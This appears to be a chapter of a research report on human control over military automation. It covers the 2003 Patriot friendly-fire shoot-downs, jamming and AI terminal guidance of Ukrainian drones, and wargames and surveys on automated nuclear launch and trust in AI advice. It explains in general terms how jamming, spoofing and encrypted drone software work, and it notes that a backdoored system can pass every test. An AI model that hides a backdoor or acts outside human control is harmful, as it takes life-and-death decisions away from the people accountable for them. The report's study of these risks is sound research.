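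The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists many causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The aircraft's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could check the encrypted IFF signal but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

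If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

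Hawley blames reliance on the automatic mode for both 2003 shoot-downs, but according to the British account, the crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire the missile itself. Leaving the decision to people did not help much, because nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the computer that had misidentified it.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode and could still detect and classify targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thought commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement. They could have switched to semi-automatic mode, but Hawley considered that too slow for ballistic missiles. Standby was a compromise that added a human check but delayed firing slightly.

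It did not address the radars, which could still alarm friendly pilots. Between the two shoot-downs, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot took the battery for an Iraqi one and fired on the radar, though nobody died. This time the potentially fatal mistake was the pilot's, but it followed a lesser one by the machine.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad. Hawley gives the most detailed account of what happened on the ground. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot, so the first launcher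 to become ready fired. The interceptor was a new type that uses its own seeker to hit the target directly. It found White's aircraft instead of a ballistic missile, and the collision killed him.

According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley called this hindsight and argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the soldiers responsible either.

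If Hawley is right, the new safeguard helped to cause the second shoot-down. With launchers on standby, ordering one back to ready amounted to firing it, but the order still sounded like preparation. Commanders had added a human decision without making sure that the person giving the order knew it would fire a missile. The same order would have been harmless with the computer in semi-automatic mode.

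The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then took away their authority to fire without approval from its own controllers, even in self-defence. Hawley thought that approval would often take too long to stop a ballistic missile, and that the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war. The batteries never fired again during the invasion, but they faced no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one.

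Over the whole campaign, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. A complete ban on Patriot fire from the first day would have saved both aircraft but let through all nine missiles, when commanders were worried about chemical warheads. But by early April American troops were close to Baghdad, and the Air Force may have judged that Iraq had few missiles left to fire.

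### Why a reliable system was so dangerous

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance and called its defence against missiles "a substantial success". The batteries had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and had almost certainly stopped at least eight. The board also pointed out how many chances there had been for a mistake. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had seen every sortie, the rate of fatal errors per sighting would have been

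2 / (41,000 × 60) ≈ 0.8 in a million

The true rate was higher, because no battery could see every aircraft, but it was still tiny. The share of engagements that hit a friendly aircraft was very different:

2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

The two figures are consistent because friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a very rare error made up a large share of Patriot's engagements. A crew that watched the system classify aircraft correctly for weeks could reasonably come to trust it, but that experience would give it little evidence about whether the next "missile" was real. In a heavier attack, with 200 incoming missiles and the same two errors, only about 1% of engagements would be mistaken, and stopping to check each one might cause more deaths than it prevented.

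The board thought Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. Its other two main complaints had little to do with automation. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems also shared too little information, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

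Hawley put more weight on the crews. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked how soldiers could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubted they could. A person who only supervises a machine gradually loses the feel for the situation and the skill to take over, a problem that later experiments on over-trust have also explored. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Pentagon required human control over such weapons, but Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined it and that officials thought "a warm body" at the console was enough.

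Hawley had been warning the Army since 1992, so he had an interest in concluding that he was right. But a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that his old paper had predicted everything that went wrong, and the British inquiry independently criticised the way operators were trained to trust the system.

The fear in this case was of error. The published findings describe overly broad criteria, broken equipment and misplaced trust, and none of them suggests that Iraq had tampered with a battery or that the manufacturer had hidden something in it. The Defense Science Board may have considered enemy interference, since the National Security Agency briefed it on the security of the encrypted IFF signal and its full report is classified. But malfunction had already killed three people, which gave commanders enough reason to restrict the batteries without suspecting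 sabotage.

### How long the restraint lasted

In 2017 Hawley reported that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot, 14 years after taking it. The Army had also accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire and taught operators to question the computer's output. But training was not much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became highly skilled. During tests of new software, crews still made the kinds of mistakes that had caused the deaths in 2003. The automatic mode remained, and Hawley thought armies needed something like it against large missile attacks.

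One such attack came in June 2025, when American and Qatari Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed it was the largest single Patriot engagement in American history and said that the crews had "only seconds to make complex decisions", according to 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack ‘largest single Patriot engagement in US military history’*. With so little time, Air Force controllers probably could not have approved each shot separately. They may have given permission in advance, but the rules for that night are not public.

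The closest repeat of 2003 happened at sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both aviators survived. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a Navy investigation that blamed a rapid series of missteps, along with rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it.

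The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has brought more friendly-fire losses, but the known causes have been different. Aircrew can evidently misidentify a friendly jet without any error by a Patriot computer. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a ground battery. But according to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, early findings pointed to a single Kuwaiti fighter that had fired three missiles. Pavithran (2026), in *F-16 downed near Strait of Hormuz in 'friendly fire' incident*, reported Central Command's preliminary assessment that another American aircraft had apparently caused the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December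 by targeting it in error. Iran claims that the Americans hit it deliberately.

The known Patriot accident in this war differed from the friendly-fire deaths of 2003. Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* concluded that an interceptor, probably from an American battery, had exploded at low altitude over a residential neighbourhood. Such an explosion endangers people under the missile's path, but it does not show that the system again misidentified a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

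No public order shows that any of these incidents led commanders to restrict Patriot as they had in 2003. Some officers want to loosen control of the airspace instead. In a paper listed in Air University's *Epic Fury*, Gronemeyer and colleagues argue from the war in Ukraine that centralised planning is too slow and fragile to handle mass missile and drone attacks. They recommend giving forward command posts advance authority to manage the airspace around them. This would move decisions back towards the units the Air Force stopped trusting in 2003, though it would not by itself let a computer fire.

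## Jamming and drone autonomy in the war in Ukraine

A drone pilot may be ten kilometres from the aircraft, unlike a Patriot crew, which sits close to the system it supervises. An enemy can therefore disrupt human control of a drone by cutting the connection between pilot and aircraft. Both armies in Ukraine have tried to do this since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Both have also looked for drones that can keep working without the connection, so fear of interference in this war can be a reason to remove human control.

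### What interference does to a drone

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four propellers. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera and usually flies it straight into the target. The drone needs one radio link for the pilot's commands and another for the video. Long-range drones also use satellite navigation, usually GPS.

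Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise. It can cut off the command link a pilot uses to steer a drone and the video the pilot uses to see. A drone that loses GPS may be unable to determine its position. Spoofing sends false signals that the receiver treats as real, so the drone miscalculates its position and flies to the wrong place. Jamming mostly makes a weapon fail when its owner needs it, while spoofing can make it do something the enemy wants. An enemy that captures a drone gets the aircraft and any software on it.

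American forces had trouble with drone communication links long before the war in Ukraine. In 2009 they found video from their own Predator drones on the laptops of militants in Iraq, who had recorded the unencrypted signal with a program that cost about $26. The militants apparently could not control the drones. The Pentagon kept flying them and worked on encrypting the video.

In December 2011 a secret American reconnaissance drone, the RQ-170, came down almost intact in Iran. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot. Iran then spoofed its GPS, he said, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the cause remains disputed. If the engineer was right, the automatic switch to autopilot made it possible for Iran to capture the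 drone.

The small drones in Ukraine are far cruder. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives one of the few counts of their results by someone who flew with them. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. The team's drones used unencrypted analogue radio and had no GPS receiver. In 43% of sorties, the drone hit the target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31%, unannounced Ukrainian jamming in about 3%, and signals from other drones in at least another 3%. The success rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions that the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference. The figures come from only one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, but Jajcay was not selling a product.

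### Letting the drone finish

Drones can withstand jamming better if an onboard computer flies the last part of the attack. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews, describes how this works with VGI-9, a widely used guidance system. The pilot flies towards the target area while watching the signal quality on the screen. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed zone. After finding a target, the pilot locks the system onto it and the computer flies the drone in. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link still works.

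The method works because many Russian jammers protect only the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target. ZIR, another Ukrainian system, can lock on from a kilometre away. The pilot chooses the target and loses control only over the last 300 metres or so, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses in about 11 seconds. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a weapon would be semi-autonomous.

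According to CSIS, guidance of this kind raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and an attack needs one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures deserve some caution because they come from interviews, mostly about the war up to 2024, and several interviewees make guidance systems. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits its own ranges only if the rate rose from 20% to 70%, the smallest increase they allow. The equipment is cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module with a camera and a small computer for $50 to $100.

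Ukraine was slow to buy drones with AI features. In 2024 it ordered 10,000, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reports Ukraine's claim that AI took over when drones lost their signal during an attack on Russian aircraft. But at the time, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, thought neither side was using AI drones at scale. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for medium-range drones.

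Drones that fly deep into Russia need protection from GPS jamming and spoofing too. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) summarises the defence ministry's explanation that the drone's computer works out its position by matching camera images of roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. False GPS signals do little harm to a drone that can navigate this way.

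### Keeping the pilot on a cable

The other answer to jamming is to keep the pilot but replace the radio link with a thin glass fibre that unwinds from a spool on the drone. These fibre-optic drones have no radio signal to jam, and the pilot gets a clear picture all the way to the target. Russia adopted the technology widely in 2024. The Atlantic Council concluded that these drones had helped make Ukraine's hold on part of Russia's Kursk region unsustainable before Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025. That summer Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, conceded that Russia was ahead in both the number and the range of its fibre-optic drones, as Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) reported.

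Ukraine then quickly expanded its supply of fiber-optic drones. According to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), it delivered 374,000 in 2025 and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026. The monthly average rose from about 31,000 to at least 86,000. Drones from volunteers would be additional. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025) puts Russian production at more than 50,000 a month, but the figure comes from the head of a Russian drone developer, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

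In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), Serhii Melnyk, who heads an analysis section at Ukraine's 69th centre, estimated that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15% of Ukraine's drones along the front at the start of 2026. By September, they made up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, though that figure covers only one force. Ukraine was also buying many more drones of every kind. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported deliveries at almost 3.7 times the level of the same period in 2025, which is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the title.

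The cable is expensive. Jajcay found in 2025 that a drone with 10 kilometres of fibre cost about twice as much as a radio drone of similar range. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* reported in spring 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while an ordinary radio drone could cost as little as $350.

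### When autonomy pays for itself

Jajcay's count makes it possible to estimate how much jamming it takes before an army gains from removing the pilot. Interference stopped about 37% of the team's sorties. Of the other 63%, about two thirds succeeded (43 / 63 ≈ 68%). Suppose that onboard guidance and fibre both achieve that 68% however heavy the jamming is. Then

cost per hit = cost per sortie / (share of sorties that escape interference × 0.68)

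The share of guided and fibre-optic drones that escape jamming is 100%. Jajcay's team spent about $500 in materiel per sortie with a radio-controlled drone. A guidance module adds $100, bringing the cost to $600, and fibre doubles it to $1,000.

| Radio sorties lost to interference | Radio only | Radio with guidance | Fibre-optic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $810 | $880 | $1,470 |
| 37% | $1,160 | $880 | $1,470 |
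| 75% | $2,930 | $880 | $1,470 |

Autonomous guidance pays for itself only when jamming stops more than a sixth of sorties by radio-controlled drones, and fibre-optic control only when jamming stops more than half. Enemy jamming can therefore create demand for autonomy even if nobody thinks the machine has better judgement than the pilot.

ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that lost communications are the strongest military case for removing immediate human control. But it also points out that nobody can then call the weapon back if it has chosen wrongly. An army that uses autonomy to get around jamming also exposes itself to other kinds of interference, since an enemy can try to fool the software with decoys or misleading data. A small attack drone is a partial exception to Avin and Amadae's point that isolating a computer limits its autonomy, because its camera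 is enough to guide it for the last few hundred metres.

### Why armies still buy cable

By these figures, autonomous guidance is cheaper than fibre-optic cable at every level of jamming. If guidance works as well as its makers say, Ukraine's enormous purchases of cable are hard to explain.

Part of the explanation is that the software cannot do everything a pilot does. CSIS found that VGI-9 could bring a drone to a tank but could not guarantee a hit on its weak points. Fog, darkness, dense towns, decoys and camouflage all make targets harder to recognise. The pilot also has to find the target before the computer can lock on, and a wide-area jammer can prevent that. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can search, choose an aiming point and call off the attack at any moment. The drone can also land beside a road and wait for hours, because it has no radio transmitter to drain its battery. In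 March, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) found that military AI in Ukraine mostly kept a human in the loop. In September, the news agency UNN still judged in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026) that AI could not fully replace the operator.

Ukraine's leaders were willing to pay to keep drones connected to their operators by fibre. Early in 2026 the price of fibre rose and then swung by a factor of two to six, and manufacturers with fixed-price contracts risked failing to deliver. The defence ministry changed the contracts so that payments rose with the price of cable, though it could have let the orders lapse and spent the money on guidance modules instead. Interfax-Ukraine's *HQ meeting decides to enhance 'Drone Line' defense* reports that the country's top command also gave particular attention to making more fibre-optic drones, with range and accuracy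 in mind.

Field commanders also favoured fibre-optic drones because they wanted drones that reached the target. Maksym Buhel, who leads a drone battalion, told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre was "critically important right now" and that there was not nearly enough of it. The commander of the K-2 regiment predicted in March that 2025 would be the year of fibre-optics, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *Drone warfare in Ukraine*. Neither gave distrust of AI as a reason for preferring a cable. Several pilots whom Jajcay knew resisted using fibre because a snagged or tangled cable can mean losing the drone. Soldiers in CEPA's *A new and more deadly drone on Russia's battlefields* mentioned its limited range and preparation time.

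Jamming does not force an army to give up human control, at least over short distances, because pilots can steer drones through fibre-optic cable. But the popularity of these drones is weak evidence that Ukrainians keep pilots because they fear disloyal machines. They would probably have bought just as many if they had trusted the software's loyalty completely and doubted only its ability to recognise targets.

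Distance is a better test, because the length of the cable limits how far a fibre-optic drone can fly. Most Ukrainian units fly these drones 15 to 25 kilometres, though Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, found 100-kilometre reels on sale in Russia in November. But the Hornet, a $5,000 AI-enabled drone, can reach targets 200 kilometres away, and some Ukrainian drones fly more than 1,000 kilometres. Autonomy has spread fastest in navigation and the final approach, where it replaces a link that the enemy can attack. Even so, the Hornet's operators stay connected to it through Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor's *Unmanned Tech Brief*. Starlink is very hard to jam, and where such a link is available, Ukraine has kept a person connected to a drone that could finish an attack alone.

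Some weapons may have gone further. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 without human oversight. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the V2U, a Russian strike drone that picks its own targets, which Ukrainian forces intercepted near Pokrovsk in October 2025. Choosing a target is a much larger step than holding a course for 11 seconds. Jamming may have encouraged that step, but neither account establishes this.

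A shortage of soldiers probably matters more than jamming for these larger ambitions. Ukrainian officers and officials told CSIS that their main goal was to take people out of direct combat, because Russia has far more soldiers. They wanted as much autonomy as proved useful, with human input limited to decisions about engaging targets. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). The shortage would give Ukraine reason to pursue this even without Russian jamming.

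### Foreign parts and captured software

An enemy or a supplier can also interfere with a drone before it takes off. Ukraine depends heavily on China, which is friendly with Russia and has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. Yet both armies import most of their optical fibre from China, often from the same companies. In *Defense Forces' arsenal reinforced with new interceptor drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts more than 80 fibre-optic models that it authorised in a single year as domestically produced, but drones assembled in Ukraine can still use Chinese fibre.

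The documented worry about Chinese suppliers is that they will stop selling or raise prices. A backdoor would be much easier to hide in a radio or flight computer than in optical fiber. Ukraine has responded by making more itself. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) describes a move since 2022 from off-the-shelf parts to Ukrainian systems for communications, navigation and autonomy. Security may have been one motive, but soldiers also wanted suppliers who fixed faults. A commander in Euromaidan Press' *95% made in Ukraine* said that 95% of his unit's long-range drones were Ukrainian, and complained that foreign makers responded poorly to problems. The ban and the complaints changed where Ukraine bought its drones, but it kept using more of them.

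Saboteurs have also tampered with drone equipment in the supply chain. In February 2025 Russian media reported that video goggles donated to drone pilots contained hidden explosives and had injured several of them. This gave Russia reason to inspect donated equipment, but it did not lead Russia to give up drones. Russia's production of fibre-optic models doubled that year.

Captured software is a greater worry for autonomous drones than for simple ones, because there is more to steal. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks. Ukrainian companies therefore encrypt their AI software, and VGI-9 requires a PIN before each mission so that a captor cannot use its targeting. Like the coded locks on nuclear weapons, the PIN restricts who can use the weapon. It does not return control to a person during the attack, and it makes autonomy easier to accept because the enemy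 gains less from a captured drone.

Ukraine's use of Starlink shows how much dependence on a foreign company an army will tolerate. By spring 2026 Russian forces had lost nearly all access to the network, and Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that the loss was game-changing. Ukraine had seen how badly such a loss can hurt an army, but it kept using Starlink for its own drones, including the Hornet, because the network was working in its favour and neither side had anything comparable.

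## Experiments and surveys with officers, officials and the public

Jamming in Ukraine gave both armies a reason to want drones that could finish an attack without a pilot. Similarly, when researchers told players in a nuclear wargame that an enemy could cut them off from their own weapons, some teams planned to hand the launch decision to junior commanders or to an automatic system.

Researchers can rarely separate one fear from the others in historical cases. In a game or a survey, they can change a single fact and compare the answers. But participants know that nobody will die if they are wrong, and most have never had to make such a decision.

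### A nuclear network the enemy can switch off

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the wargame for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University and the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. About 71% of the players were American, and about one in six had nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country and wrote plans for two crises. In the first, a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a border region and took over the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

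The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams learned that the enemy had a way into their nuclear command network and could probably cut off their ability to launch. Others learned that they could do the same to the enemy. A third group learned both, and a control group learned neither. Nobody knew how long such a cyber-attack would work, and the vulnerable teams did not know how to fix the weakness.

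| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber-weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the second crisis, 81% of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The figure was almost 90% for teams with a cyber-weapon and lowest for teams that had only the vulnerability.

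The differences in the first crisis could easily be chance. If each group had about 29 teams, 41% and 28% are roughly 12 and 8 teams. The figures for nuclear use are more convincing. About nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had a cyber-weapon. If the cyber-weapon made no difference, the probability that all nine would have had one is about 1 in 500 (0.5⁹).

Fear of hacking did not make players fire first. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first crisis and 48% in the second thought the vulnerability had led to more nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their weapons would work. The restraint they reported was in firing the weapons, not in automating them.

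Fear of hacking made teams more willing to delegate or automate control of their nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues report that many vulnerable teams turned to pre-delegation or automation. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to protect its command network by moving it to "an autonomous level". A team that was vulnerable but also had the cyber-weapon let lower-level commanders retaliate after a nuclear attack, or after a successful cyber-attack on the network alone, and planned to tell the enemy so. Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war, so a conventional defeat could have triggered nuclear war.

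The article quotes these plans but does not count them, so readers cannot tell how much more common they were than in the control group. Not every player drew the same conclusion. One wrote that the vulnerability had encouraged autonomy but also "de-digitization", a return to older analogue equipment that is harder to hack.

The kind of vulnerability also matters. The enemy in this game could stop a launch but could not cause one, so the vulnerability threatened "always" but not "never". Delegation and automation are understandable answers to that problem, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter to solve a similar one. The researchers did not tell any group that an enemy could trick the network into launching. That briefing would have made an automatic system look much more dangerous, and teams might have wanted more people involved.

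Teams that chose automation also had to assume that the enemy could not hack the new system as easily as the old network. The game never tested this assumption, because each team made one plan per crisis and no opponent responded. The game therefore supports the idea that fear of losing communications can reduce human control, but it provides little evidence about how leaders would act if they thought the enemy might have subverted the system making the decisions.

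Players also tended to trust their cyber-weapon and play down their own vulnerability, although the briefings described the two in almost the same words. Some planned to patch the vulnerability without having been told where it was. In the second crisis, a little over 30% of the teams without a cyber-weapon included one in their plans. If real leaders think like this, many may never fear subversion enough to automate less.

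Schneider and colleagues recommend a remedy that leaves people in charge, which is to build networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes so that no single attack can disable the whole network. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* similarly argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A leader who expects orders to get through has less reason to delegate authority in advance.

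### Threats that nobody can call off

At least two of the teams wanted the enemy to know that retaliation no longer depended on the central leadership. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 British citizens to test how such an announcement might affect the people it was meant to frighten. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people would control the launch as usual, while others read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention.

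Citizens were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat if it was automatic. Members of parliament did not, on average, find the automatic threat more believable, but they were nine points more likely to support backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and that this made some of them more cautious. The nine-point gap might also be due to chance, which could easily produce a gap of that size if about 50 politicians read each version. The 13-point gap among 1,000 citizens is hard to explain by chance.

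The experiment gives leaders a reason to accept less control, since a threat may work better if they cannot withdraw it. That reason is weaker in practice because respondents had to accept that the automatic system existed, while a real government would have to convince its enemies and would be unlikely to show them the code. It could also claim to have automated the launch while secretly keeping a person in charge, which would bring some of the benefit without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim might be more believable from an autocratic regime known to distrust its own military. That distrust would already give the regime a motive to automate.

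Experienced officials may react less to an enemy's AI than the British public did. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. Organisers randomly varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI and found no observable effect on strategy. But those games concerned AI across the rival's whole security apparatus, which is much less alarming than a computer with authority to launch.

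### Soldiers, drones and distant pilots

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, who also led the nuclear wargame, conducted the best-known survey about trust in military drones. Between 2014 and early 2015, they asked roughly 450 soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone in various situations. The soldiers generally preferred a crewed aircraft when friendly troops were under fire.

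Human pilots flew those drones from bases far from the fighting. Some soldiers described the pilots as "coffee-drinking gamers" with no emotional connection to the troops below. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, traced another part of the problem to the "soda straw" view from a drone's camera, which shows a small area in great detail but little of its surroundings. These complaints about detached pilots and poor visibility have little to do with a machine turning against its owner.

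Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They found little evidence for their hypothesis that experience creates trust. Soldiers who had controlled armed drones in combat were no more likely to prefer them. Those who had directed an above-average share of their strikes with drones liked them slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The result for contact with drone pilots was closer to significance but also fell short (p = 0.11).

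Critics thought the survey had mistaken unfamiliarity for distrust. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard complained in War on the Rocks that the original article did not report how many respondents had ever called in support from a drone. A later reply there cited the battle for Raqqa in Syria, where allied forces kept asking for armed drones although other aircraft were available. The survey also used a snowball sample, in which participants recruit people they know, so the respondents may not have been typical. Macdonald and Schneider accepted that their results reflected opinion at one point in time and might be out of date.

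### Who follows a machine's advice

Seeing whether people take a machine's advice is a better test of their trust in AI than asking their opinion of it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing.

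Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice without good reason. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew least about AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people learn its limits as they come to know more.

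Asked about AI in general, 43% of participants called it dangerous and 36% called it sinister. The "sinister" item is about as close as any of these surveys came to asking about disloyalty, since people would hardly call a machine sinister just because it was broken. Participants still did not shun the AI's advice, and when the adviser was still in testing, they changed their answers more often for the AI than for the human. They may have taken its advice despite these opinions because nothing was at stake in the game, or because a program that identifies aircraft does not seem sinister.

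Future officers were more worried about AI than similar members of the public, but less likely to think it malicious. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They scored each opinion as the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed. The cadets scored 36 on whether AI is dangerous, compared with 16 for the comparison group, and −33 on whether it is sinister, compared with 7.

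The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which may reflect confidence in their own eyesight as much as distrust of AI. The comparison is also weaker because the cadets answered three years later than the public, after AI had become much more familiar, and were better at the task before they received any advice. Their lower rate of automation bias still remained after statistical adjustment for skill, age and knowledge of AI.

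Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Relying on test results is sensible when the danger is ordinary error, but a system with a backdoor can pass every test. An officer who has learned to trust whatever performs well in trials may therefore be badly prepared for subversion.

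Trusting a computer too much or too little can kill people. In 2003, Patriot crews believed a computer that was wrong. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

More senior officers gave practical and legal reasons for distrust. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology, with randomly varied features, and rated their trust in working with it from one to five. Officers trusted a system more if people supervised it, if it was precise and did not kill, if it protected troops and civilians and helped the mission succeed, and if its use complied with international law. They trusted lethal systems that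 acted autonomously much less. One officer wanted precision above 95% from a strike system "without a human to hold accountable".

None of the factors Lushenko reports concerns tampering or secret control by a manufacturer. Accountability comes closest, since a program cannot be punished, but officers may want someone to blame for a mistake just as much as for a betrayal. Lushenko's sample was small and not representative of American officers.

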